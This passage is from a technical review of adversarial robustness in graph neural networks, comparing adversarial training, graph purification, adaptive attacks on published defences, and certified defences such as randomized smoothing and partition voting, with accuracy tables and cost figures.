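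Most studies add self-training because graphs have few labels. They first train an ordinary network and use its predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled nodes, then train a new network on all the nodes. This step often raises accuracy by itself, which matters for the comparisons below.

### A test that memorisation can pass

Early studies of adversarial training used the transductive setting, where the training graph includes the test nodes and their genuine links, and the attacker altered that graph after training. Gosch and colleagues showed that a trivial defence is perfectly robust in this setting. It stores the clean graph and classifies that instead of the altered one. Its predictions never change, so its worst-case accuracy equals its clean accuracy. If the underlying network has the lowest possible clean error, this defence is an optimal solution to the min-max problem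 in adversarial training.

Trained networks can learn a similar shortcut. On Cora, Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained, using provisional labels from the clean graph. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore edges and recall the provisional label associated with each node's features. For a GCN, most of the robustness that earlier work credited to adversarial training came from self-training on such labels, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the GCN less robust.

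A defence that memorises the training graph would be useless on a platform where new accounts keep arriving. Gosch and colleagues therefore moved to the inductive setting. They removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation, so a defence could not classify them by relying on a memorised graph.

They also changed the network. A GCN combines neighbours' values by a fixed rule, which leaves training little room to adapt to false links. GPRGNN, the flexible network in the Cora experiment, instead learns how much weight to give each distance:

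$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{r=0}^{R} \gamma_r\,\hat A^{\,r} H\right).$$

An ordinary neural network computes $H$ from each node's own features, and $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. The trainable number $\gamma_r$ sets the influence of values that have travelled $r$ steps. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the network ignores edges.

How far training moves in that direction depends on the attacker used. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore almost all links when the attacker had only a global budget, but kept using them when a local budget also applied. To train and test with both budgets, Gosch and colleagues developed LR-BCD, a version of the PR-BCD attack that, on most graphs, limits the number of links changed at each node to half the number it started with. This cap also makes over-robustness less of a confound, since fewer nodes lose most of their original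 surroundings.

Networks trained against LR-BCD withstood attacks better than ordinary ones, even though they used a wider range of frequencies and fitted the integral Lipschitz condition for stable filters less well. The condition is evidently a poor guide to which trained networks resist attacks.

### Changes in clean accuracy

The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy in the inductive setting, with PR-BCD as the attack in both training and testing. The test budget is 25% of the number of links of the test nodes. On Cora, this allows roughly 130 edge changes for a test set of about 270 papers.

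| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8% | 79.9% | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 83.5% | 82.5% | 46.6% | 69.0% |
| PubMed | 78.8% | 80.4% | 42.7% | 68.8% |
| WikiCS | 72.8% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| Squirrel | 40.4% | 38.4% | 15.3% | 28.9% |
| Artificial graph, mostly cross-class links | 85.9% | 85.5% | 55.6% | 60.9% |

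When LR-BCD was the attack in both training and testing, clean accuracy on Cora rose from 81.8% to 82.4%, and accuracy under attack rose from 61.7% to 70.0%. Across both attacks and all six graphs, the change in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points on Squirrel to a gain of 1.7 on PubMed. Each figure is an average over only three random splits of the data, and the standard errors often exceed one point, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

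Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, report a larger rise. On Cora, GPRGNN's clean accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.4%, its accuracy under a 25% PR-BCD attack from 65.6% to 72.5%, and its accuracy under LR-BCD from 65.9% to 73.4%. They noticed that attacks tend to increase a middle range of the adjacency matrix's singular values, so their method adds the sum of these values to the inner maximisation so that training favours graphs distorted in the same way.

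The method adds computation to adversarial training. Calculating all the singular values of a graph with 1,000 nodes took 3.9 seconds per round. On PubMed, which has about 20,000 nodes, the full method ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte processor. Two approximations cut the time to 0.1 and 0.05 seconds. They also did better on Cora, with clean accuracies of 85.4% and 84.7%.

Some reported gains depend on a weak baseline. On CiteSeer, Liu and colleagues give the clean accuracy of ordinary GPRGNN as 74.4% in one comparison and 63.6% in another, so their method's 76.5% is a gain of about 2 or 13 points, depending on the baseline. On an artificial graph whose links mostly join nodes of different classes, they report a rise from 61.5% to 90.4%, but Gosch and colleagues reached about 86% on a similar graph with ordinary training.

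### Separating the defence from the extra labels

Self-training can also hide the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues used the two together, so comparing their results with ordinary training mixes the two effects. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, measured them separately on Cora. A GCN had a clean accuracy of 79.4% with ordinary training, 82.5% with self-training alone, and 80.3% with both self-training and adversarial training against PR-BCD. Adding adversarial training to self-training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, even though the combination was 0.9 points above ordinary training.

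The corresponding loss for GPRGNN was 1.6 points, from 81.1% to 79.5%. Across four types of network and two training attacks, accuracy ranged from 2.2 points below self-training to 1.3 points above it, and averaged 0.9 points below.

Lee and Park attribute the loss to a conflict within the training objective. If a share $\lambda$ of the nodes has no altered links close enough to affect them, the loss splits into two parts:

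$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{unaffected}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{affected}}.$$

A large attack can change a node's surroundings so much that its old label no longer fits, and the second part then trains the network on misleading examples. The split helps explain why most researchers keep the training budget low, which leaves the network exposed to stronger attacks. But the split does not prove that a conflict is inevitable, because one network might do well on both parts.

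Their alternative, purification, trains the classifier in the usual way and relies on a second network, the purifier, to resist attacks by cleaning the graph first. To train the purifier, they add 1.5 random false links for every real one, hide a fifth of all links, and vary the strength of the rest. The purifier, which never uses class labels, learns to give real links high scores and false links low ones. At test time it replaces each link's strength with that link's score, repeats this up to five times, and passes the result to the classifier.

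The next table compares the approaches on Cora under a 25% PR-BCD attack. All the classifiers used self-training. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP gives each distance a fixed weight.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, purifier | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
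| GCN | 82.5% | 80.3% | 81.6% | 52.7% | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| GAT | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 36.5% | 51.2% | 69.3% |
| GPRGNN | 81.1% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 51.8% | 61.1% | 70.2% |
| APPNP | 82.3% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 71.4% |

Adversarial training lowered the GCN's accuracy both on clean data and under attack. GPRGNN lost 1.6 points on clean data but gained 9.3 under attack, which fits the view of Gosch and colleagues that a network has to be flexible to benefit from adversarial training. The purifier reduced clean accuracy on Cora by at most 0.9 points and gave more protection than adversarial training in every row of the table.

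On OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, the purifier did less well. Clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.1%, while accuracy under a 25% attack rose only from 43.1% to 49.2%. The attack was also easier to withstand, because Lee and Park designed it against an undefended GCN and then applied the same edge changes to the purified network.

### Why many reported bargains fail

SVD-GCN, an older defence, looks worthwhile when tested against the same kind of transferred attack. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the largest singular values, on the theory that false links mostly affect the smaller ones. In Lee and Park's tests on CiteSeer, its accuracy was 4.8 points lower than a GCN's on clean data and 19.8 points higher under a 25% attack.

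An attacker who knows about the simplification can avoid it. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven popular ones before running any experiments, and designed an adaptive attack for each (*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*). By changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML after training, they reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 9%. Against these attacks, most of the seven were little or no better than an undefended GCN, and some were worse.

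The attack on SVD-GCN estimates how much of each new link will survive the defence's simplification of the graph and uses its budget on those that will. Jaccard-GCN, another of the seven defences, deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, so the attacker adds links only between nodes similar enough to pass. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

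Even an attack that uses the defended network's gradients can be too weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that numerical problems inside a defence can hide useful gradients. The usual training loss is also a poor target for the attack, because it keeps rising as wrong predictions get worse, so the attack wastes allowed changes on nodes that are already misclassified.

They did not test adversarial training or the newer purifier. Gosch and colleagues, as well as Lee and Park, did attack their own defences adaptively, so their results are more credible than those from transferred attacks. But when a purifier processes the graph up to five times before classification, the gradients used to attack it have more chances to become inaccurate, and an attack designed specifically for the purifier might do better.

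Attacks with the same name and budget may also differ in strength between studies. Under a 25% PR-BCD attack on Cora, GPRGNN with ordinary training had an accuracy of 49.4% in Lee and Park's tests, 52.0% in Gosch and colleagues' and 65.6% in Liu and colleagues'. If Liu and colleagues' attack was weaker, their defended network may be less robust than it appears.

### A large benchmark with less informed attackers

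In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues instead assumed that neither side knows the other's method, and they excluded attacks designed around each defence's mechanism. They did run an adaptive version of PR-BCD, which differed little from the ordinary one.

Defences look much better under these conditions. GNNGuard, one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. With a single change per target on Cora, Nettack flipped 6.8% of its targets when GNNGuard was used, compared with 29.6% for the undefended GCN described earlier. GNNGuard's average across seven attacks and three citation networks was 5.0%. The two studies are compatible if GNNGuard mainly stops attackers who do not know that it is there.

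The benchmark also included a simple attack that chooses links from nodes' features and numbers of links, without using gradients. On citation networks, it was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models. It was the strongest in 19 of the 45 test-time settings against defended models. The sophisticated attacks had optimised their changes against an undefended model, and they lost much of their advantage against defended ones.

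The benchmark's measure also reflects little of the accuracy a defence gives up. It counts only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a defence can lower clean accuracy without worsening its score. On Chameleon, a graph with many links between classes, GNNGuard deleted every link. No edge attack could then change its predictions, so its misclassification rate was 0%.

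Ngo and colleagues found two other choices that can distort results. Earlier studies usually picked targets at random or by the confidence of the prediction. This left out many of the well-connected nodes that are hardest to attack, so these studies overstate how fragile undefended GNNs are. Many studies also attacked networks with fixed settings, whereas a practitioner would tune the settings on validation data. For one combination of attack and network, tuning changed the misclassification rate by an average of 15.3 points. The tuned networks were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, but sometimes harder on PubMed. A defence's apparent benefit can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the undefended network.

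The benchmark is also transductive, so its test-time results are open in principle to the memorisation problem that Gosch and colleagues identified.

### Robustness to edges against robustness to text

When nodes contain text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's profile, an attacker can forge the text as well as the links. A network that relies less on links has to rely more on text, so defending it against forged links may make it more vulnerable to forged text.

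*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found a trade-off between resisting edge attacks and resisting text attacks across ten datasets. The edge attacks changed 20% of the links at test time, and the text attacks replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with text from a language model. GNNGuard ranked near the top against edge attacks but did badly against text attacks, while a plain GCN showed the reverse. Like GNNGuard, language models fine-tuned to classify a node from its own and its neighbours' text resisted edge attacks better than text attacks.

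Edge attacks did more damage on datasets where neighbours were more useful, such as networks of shopping products. They did little harm on PubMed, where neighbours added little because a paper's text is already a strong indicator of its subject.

Lei and colleagues proposed SFT-auto, which first tries to identify whether an attack has targeted a node's text or its links. They train a language model to recognise text that does not belong to its node. If the model flags a node, it ignores that node's text and uses the node's neighbours instead. If a node differs from most of its neighbours, the method discards its links to dissimilar nodes. SFT-auto ranked well against both types of attack. It needs up to 30% more training examples, and flagged nodes must go through the language model twice.

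The study provides little evidence about clean accuracy, because it deliberately compared models that were similarly accurate on unaltered data and mainly reports average ranks. It does show that a defence can seem to provide robustness with little loss of accuracy because it was tested only against attacks on edges.

Better text features can reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to edge attacks. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) replaced simple word-based features with ones from language models. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Mettack, a poisoning attack, changed 20% of the edges. The richer features come from E5-Large, a language model with 300 million parameters. The clean accuracies are calculated from the attacked accuracies and relative drops reported in the study.

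| Dataset | Clean, simple features | Clean, E5-Large | Attacked, simple features | Attacked, E5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 84.4% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| PubMed | 86.2% | 93.1% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Shopping products (sample) | 65.9% | 85.0% | 63.8% | 83.2% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 on (sample) | 57.7% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 70.0% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose on every graph. This fits the pattern in the CSBM, where ignoring edges reduces accuracy less when the features are better. The last dataset is newer than the training data of many language models, so prior exposure to the papers is unlikely to have improved the results there.

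The improvement requires more computation and a language model trained on a vast quantity of text. It is also not universal, since a GCN on PubMed was slightly less accurate under the same attack with features from LLaMA-2, a much larger language model, than with simple features. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the data but not the victim's network, so an attacker who knew about the new features might do more damage.

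### Starting weights and when to stop

Some robustness may come from settings that researchers rarely report as defences. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied the random weights with which training begins. They derived an upper bound on a GCN's sensitivity to feature changes that is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right),$$

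where $T$ is the number of layers, $t$ the number of training rounds, $W_0^{(i)}$ the starting weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights towards which training converges. Smaller starting weights and fewer rounds both lower the bound. Its size has little practical meaning, however. For two layers and 100 rounds, the powers of two alone contribute a factor of about $10^{60}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate gives a tighter version.

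In experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, a GCN's clean accuracy rose during training and then levelled off. Its accuracy under attack peaked earlier and then declined while clean accuracy was still improving. Stopping training near that peak gives up a little clean accuracy for more robustness and reduces computing time.

The accuracy a GCN lost under attack also depended on the spread of its starting weights, varying by 5 to 15 points when attackers could change 30% or 40% of the edges. Another type of GNN had similar clean accuracy under several standard ways of choosing starting weights, but its accuracy under attack differed. Ennadir and colleagues describe improving robustness this way as almost free, although weights that start too close to zero can prevent a network from learning well.

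These differences are about as large as many published gains from adversarial training, so comparing a defence with an ordinary network can mislead if the two started with different weights or trained for different lengths of time.

### The size of the loss and what it buys

In the twelve GPRGNN comparisons by Gosch and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.3 points and raised accuracy under a 25% attack by an average of 13.2 points. Lee and Park's average loss of 0.9 points is a better estimate of how much accuracy the adversarial part takes away, because they compared adversarial training with self-training. Some older methods that filter the graph lose more, such as SVD-GCN, which loses 4.8 points on CiteSeer.

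These losses are small compared with the 23.3 points calculated for the CSBM at $K = 1$, but the networks are also far from fully robust. After adversarial training against PR-BCD, GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora still fell from 79.9% to 66.3% under attack. The Cora attacker was also weaker, since it could make about one change for every two test papers, whereas the CSBM attacker could replace all of a node's links. The results are compatible with the view that full robustness to the stronger attacker requires a large loss of accuracy.

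The cases where clean accuracy rose are weaker evidence for the view that accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Nobody knows how far these networks were from the best possible accuracy, and a network with room to improve can gain in both accuracy and robustness. The tests also hold the original labels fixed, while the theorem behind that view allows the correct label to change.

The measurements fit best with the third view, that trained defences lose some accuracy, but only a limited amount. They cover only a few graphs, mostly citation networks, so they do not establish a bound on the loss. The gain in robustness is also less certain than the loss of accuracy. Researchers can measure clean accuracy directly, but a stronger attack may later show that a defence is less robust than it seemed.

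## What a guarantee at prediction time costs in accuracy and computation

Unlike a trained defence, a certificate holds against every attack within its budget. Most certificates that work for any GNN rely on voting. The defender classifies many altered or reduced versions of the graph and takes the majority vote, so a few changed edges can affect only some of the votes. Each version contains less information than the full graph, which lowers accuracy, and classifying all of them takes time.

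### A guarantee from deleted edges

In the simplest form of randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the graph and deletes each edge in each copy with probability $s$. A GNN classifies the node in every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Let $p$ be that class's share of the votes.

Suppose an attacker adds $r$ edges to the graph before the defender copies it. With probability $s^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ of them. What remains is then an ordinary copy of the original graph, in which the winning class still gets a share $p$. Even if every other copy votes against it, its share is at least

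$$s^r\,p,$$

and the prediction cannot change as long as this is above one half. With $s = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the guaranteed share is 50.5% for six added edges and 45.4% for seven, so the certificate covers six.

The guarantee is stronger if the attacker deletes edges instead. A copy of the original graph lacks all $r$ deleted edges with probability $s^r$, and then looks like a copy of the attacked graph. The losing classes have $1-p$ of the votes. Even if all of those votes came from such copies, the winning class would keep at least $1 - (1-p)/s^r$ of the votes on the attacked graph. With the same numbers, this share is above one half for up to 21 deletions.

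Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that a guarantee against deletions is also useful against added edges. The graph a platform works with may already contain an attacker's edges, and deleting them would restore the original graph. If the certificate covers 21 deletions, an attacker who planted up to 21 edges cannot have changed the prediction. However, planted edges may split the vote so that the platform obtains no certificate.

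### Why deleting edges lowers accuracy

At $s = 0.9$, each copy keeps a tenth of the edges. The next table applies the formulas to a node with four links, the average on Cora. The last column assumes a unanimous vote, so no classifier can do better with this kind of noise.

| Share of edges deleted | Average links left, out of 4 | Copies in which the node has no links | Most added edges a certificate can cover |
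|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 6% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 41% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 66% | 6 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 81% | 13 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% | 68 |

In a copy where the node has no links, a message-passing network can use only the node's own features, so it gives the same answer every time. If more than half of the copies are like this, that answer wins the vote regardless of the others. A node with $d$ links loses all of them in more than half of the copies if $s^d$ is above one half, which is the same condition that limits the certificate. Therefore, if the noise is strong enough to cover six added edges, the links of any node with six or fewer don't affect its prediction.

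In the Cora-like CSBM, about 90% of nodes have six links or fewer. At $K = 1$, a classifier smoothed with $s = 0.9$ can label at most 68.4% of these nodes correctly, which is the limit for classifiers that use only features. The best classifier that can also use edges labels 91.7% of new nodes correctly.

### How many copies a guarantee needs

The defender cannot classify every possible copy, so they must estimate $p$ from a sample. If all $N$ sampled copies are assigned the same class, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/N}$, because a lower share would produce a unanimous sample less than one time in a thousand. At a deletion rate of 80%, this bound limits the certificate as follows.

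| Copies, all in agreement | Lowest plausible share | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 19 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 29 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 50 | 3 |

Covering ten more deletions takes about ten times as many copies. Using more than 1,000 copies does not cover more additions, because the deletion rate limits how many can be covered.

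Researchers commonly use 10,000 altered copies of the graph, which means 10,000 forward passes through the network instead of one. The same copies can be used for every node in the graph. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML in under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. The guarantee is still statistical, and at their confidence level of 99%, a certificate has up to a 1% chance of relying on an overestimated vote share.

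### Adding false edges to the copies

The defender can make added edges harder to exploit by also inserting random edges. Bojchevski and colleagues delete each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and insert each absent edge with probability $p_+$. Suppose the attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$. Only the pairs of nodes that the attacker changed matter, because the noise treats all other pairs in the same way before and after the attack. Let $q$ be the number of changed pairs that the noise flips in a copy of the original graph. A copy with a given $q$ is more likely to come from the original graph than from the attacked one by a factor of

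$$\eta_q = \frac{p_+^{\,q-r_d}\;p_-^{\,q-r_a}}{(1-p_+)^{\,q-r_a}\,(1-p_-)^{\,q-r_d}}.$$

In the worst case, the winning class gets its votes from the copies that become rarest after the attack, which are those with the highest $\eta_q$. The certificate assumes this case and checks whether the class still has a majority.

For example, suppose the attacker adds one edge, with $p = 0.95$, $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.1$. The edge is absent from 90% of the copies before the attack and 60% after it. In the worst case, the winning class has all the votes from copies without the edge and half the votes from copies with it, so after the attack it keeps $60\% + 20\% = 80\%$ of the votes. If edges were never inserted at random ($p_+ = 0$), it would be guaranteed only $0.6 \times 95\% = 57\%$.

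A 10% chance of inserting each absent edge gives every node in Cora-ML about 280 false links, compared with fewer than six real ones. Even a 1% chance adds 28 false links per node, and the guaranteed share in the example rises only from 57.0% to 57.6%.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smoothed GCN had a clean accuracy of 78.1% on Cora-ML with an 80% deletion rate and no inserted edges. With a 60% deletion rate and a 20% chance of insertion, clean accuracy was 14.0%, about what random guessing among seven classes would give. Certified accuracy was also 14.0% for up to 20 added edges, so the classifier was robust but useless. The inserted edges also made the graph copies denser, which increased the prediction time for 10,000 copies from 21 seconds to more than nine minutes. On PubMed, the method ran out of memory.

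*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses one probability for both insertion and deletion, and applies the noise only to the edges of the node being classified. The default probability of 30% gives a node in Cora about 800 false edges. With 50,000 noisy copies, certified accuracy was 55% for five changed edges, 50% for ten and 49% for fifteen. Less noise raised clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of changed edges grew. At a flip probability of 50%, the copies contained no information about the real edges, so the classifier used only features and certified accuracy was the same for any number of changed edges.

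Noise in the features is much less harmful. Bojchevski and colleagues tested it on Cora-ML, where the features record which words appear in a paper. A 1% chance of insertion adds about 28 false words to an average paper, which has about 50 real ones. Clean accuracy differed by at most two percentage points across the settings they compared, and some noise improved it. The table gives the average number of feature changes that a certificate covered.

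| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of inserting a word | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.7 | 2.1 |

A better network can improve these guarantees without any change to the certificate. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* reports that GCORN, the network with orthonormal weights, had higher certified accuracy than a GCN on Cora at every budget of feature changes tested.

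### The best guarantee that votes can give

Wang and colleagues proved that their certificate is tight. If it covers at most $K$ changes, then for any larger set of changes, some classifier with vote shares consistent with the estimates would either change its prediction or produce a tie. A calculation that uses only the vote shares therefore cannot extend the guarantee for that noise.

Seven added edges were too many at $s = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$ because a defender who looks only at votes on the original graph cannot rule out that the network votes "real" whenever it detects any of those edges. Such a network could vote "fake" in 95% of copies of the original graph, but in only 45.4% of copies of the attacked graph.

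A defender who also examines the network may be able to rule out changes in its prediction that smoothing alone cannot. For example, a network that ignores edges withstands any number of edge changes, yet smoothing it at $s = 0.9$ can certify only six additions. Bojchevski and colleagues list this as a limitation of smoothing, which does not account for how smoothly the network's output changes or how closely neighbours' predictions are related.

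An older certificate, which uses the weights of a GCN to bound the effect of feature changes, covered more nodes than the smoothing method when the attacker added words, and slightly fewer when the attacker deleted them. The comparison is imperfect because the older certificate applies to the GCN itself and the newer one to a smoothed version of it. Exact verifiers make the fullest use of the weights, but their running time can grow very quickly.

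### Splitting the graph into parts

Partition voting replaces random copies with a fixed division of the graph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a hash function to turn the names of each edge's two endpoints into a number, which assigns the edge to one of $T$ parts. Every part contains all the nodes and their features but only its own edges. A GNN classifies the node in each part, and the majority vote decides its class. Adding or deleting an edge changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

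Let the winning class have $c_1$ votes and the runner-up $c_2$. Each changed vote can narrow the gap by two, so the prediction is safe against

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_1 - c_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edge changes, where $t$ is 0 if the winning class would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. With 100 parts, a vote of 70 for "fake" and 30 for "real" gives $M = 20$ if ties go to "fake" and 19 if they go to "real". Unlike smoothing, the method involves no sampling, so the guarantee is certain.

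An attacker who controls an account can add many links, and each might affect a different part. Li and Wang therefore offer a second way to divide the graph, which splits each link into two one-way links and assigns all of a node's outgoing links to the same part. A new fake account can then influence other accounts in only one part, however many links it has, and changes at most one vote for each of them.

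The guarantee cannot cover changes to the features of the node being classified, such as a fraudster's edits to their own profile, although it is described as covering arbitrary changes to nodes, edges and features. Every part contains the classified node's features, so changing them can alter all $T$ votes at once.

Dividing the edges into $T$ parts also makes the classifier ignore the edges of any node that has fewer than $T/2$ of them. With 100 parts, a node with four edges has none in at least 96 parts. In those parts the network classifies the node from its features alone, so it gives the same answer each time. That answer wins by at least 96 votes to 4, and the certificate covers at least 45 edge changes.

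Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% in node classification against 200 changes. A guarantee of that size needs about 400 parts, so the classifier ignores the links of any node with fewer than about 200 links. The average node in Cora-ML has about six links. The appropriate comparison is therefore with a network that ignores edges, which is the test that Gosch, Chen and colleagues propose. Such a network would need one forward pass instead of 400.

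Features alone are often enough on these datasets, so the measured loss of clean accuracy is small. The table gives Li and Wang's results for a GCN.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Divided by edge | Divided by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| CiteSeer | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon computers | 81% | 76% | 76% |

In the CSBM at $K = 1$, by contrast, ignoring links costs 23.3 points.

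Partition voting is much faster than smoothing but slower than an ordinary GCN. On PubMed, prediction took 0.02 seconds with a GCN, 45 seconds with partition voting, and almost 17 hours with a smoothing method designed for attackers who add nodes, which used 50,000 copies. Training is also slower with partition voting, because the network has to learn from the parts as well as the whole graph. On Cora-ML, one round of training took 17 seconds instead of 0.03.

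### Repairing the copies before the vote

Lai and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy by repairing each copy or part before the GCN classifies it. SimAug, the version that generally worked best, uses the training graph to train a small model that predicts from nodes' features which pairs are likely to be linked. The model scores all pairs once. SimAug then removes low-scoring links from each copy and adds high-scoring links that are missing, making more changes when the noise is stronger.

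The usual certificate remains valid because the repair is part of the classifier that votes. An attacker who can change only edges cannot affect the scores. The next table shows results on Cora-ML. The budgets for partition voting cover additions and deletions, but those for smoothing cover only deletions.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 3 changes | Certified, 7 changes | Certified, 10 changes | Prediction time |
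|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, 20 parts | 68.3% | 67.8% | 65.1% | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| The same with SimAug | 77.0% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 6.9% | 0.07 s |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | 78.1% | 71.3% | 59.6% | 54.9% | 21 s |
| The same with SimAug | 79.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 58 s |

Repair raised clean and certified accuracy for both methods. It added 8.7 points of clean accuracy to partition voting but could not increase the maximum number of changes the guarantee covers. With 20 parts, even a unanimous vote covers ten changes only if the winning class wins ties, which is why certified accuracy collapses at ten changes.

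The gains from smoothing with a deletion rate of 80% were similar on other graphs. On CiteSeer, SimAug raised certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 51.7% to 60.8% and clean accuracy by 3.8 points. On PubMed, it raised certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 58.7% to 66.2% and clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

Lai and colleagues emphasise a much larger improvement, of more than 400% in both clean and certified accuracy, on Cora-ML with a 20% chance of insertion. The unrepaired classifier's clean accuracy in this setting was only 14.0%. SimAug raised it to 75.0%, and raised certified accuracy against 20 added edges to 71.2%, without increasing the running time. These accuracies are useful, but the percentage gain is so large mainly because the baseline was so low.

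In the same setting, certified accuracy with SimAug was 70.9% on CiteSeer and 80.0% on PubMed, whether the attacker added no edges or 20. The accuracy of a network that does not use edges would also stay constant. SimAug chooses links by comparing features, so much of the recovered accuracy probably comes from better use of features. SimAug cannot restore information that only the real edges contain.

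*AuditVotes* also includes a filter that discards votes from copies where the network is not confident. The figures above exclude this filter because the proof that it preserves the certificate is wrong. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the network is confident in only 1% of copies, all of which vote "fake". After filtering, the vote is unanimous, and the certificate covers six added edges. Suppose an attacker then adds one edge, and the network confidently votes "real" in the 10% of copies where that edge survives. After filtering, 10% of all copies vote "real" and 0.9% vote "fake", so a single added edge has changed the prediction.

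The proof doesn't account for the attack's ability to change which copies pass the filter. A sound version would count discarded votes as abstentions and calculate each class's share from all the copies. That would remove much of the apparent benefit, because discarding votes would no longer increase the winner's share.

### Losses that no method can avoid

If a certificate covers at least as many edge changes as a node has links, the earlier limit for an attacker who can delete every link applies. Among such nodes in the CSBM at $K = 1$, certified accuracy cannot exceed 68.4%, however the defender trains the network. This holds for every certificate, including those that use the network's weights.

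This limit does not apply to smaller budgets, where much of the loss comes from the voting methods. Smoothing by deletion has to remove more than half of all edges to cover one addition. Apart from ties, partition voting needs at least $2M$ parts to cover $M$ changes, so each part has at most $1/(2M)$ of the edges on average. Methods that use only the votes cannot avoid these limits, but a method that also uses the weights could.

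The computation needed for a guarantee has fallen further than the loss of accuracy. Bojchevski and colleagues cut the time needed to turn vote shares into a certificate for a large image collection from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, although classifying the copies takes as long as before. For graphs, partition voting replaces thousands of copies with tens or hundreds of parts.

Newer work on images tries to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise in the input affects the output. This made certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, it also reached a certified accuracy of 84.3% at the smallest budget tested, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier result in the comparison. The method uses information about the network as well as its votes, so the tightness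 theorem does not limit it. Applying it to graphs would be harder, because a linear approximation works best for small changes, but an edge can only be present or absent.

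## How hard it is to verify a graph neural network exactly

Unlike a certificate based only on votes, an exact verifier examines the network's weights. Given enough time, it either proves that no allowed change alters a prediction or finds a change that does, so no prediction stays in the "unknown" group.

How long exact verification takes depends on what has to be proved. A platform might ask whether anyone can flip the prediction for one account by changing up to five links in the current graph. This check is finite, but it can take a very long time. The platform might also want a guarantee that covers every graph the network could receive. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give the example of requiring the network to label as a bot any account that sends 100 or more messages a minute. Infinitely many graphs contain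 such an account, and for some kinds of network no algorithm can always tell whether a requirement like this is met.

### Checking one graph

Suppose an attacker can change any of 100 links around an account, with a budget of five. The number of graphs to check, including the original, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{100}{i} = 79{,}375{,}496.$$

A computer that classifies 1,000 graphs per second would need 22 hours for this one account. With a budget of ten, there are about 19 trillion graphs, and classifying them all would take more than 600 years.

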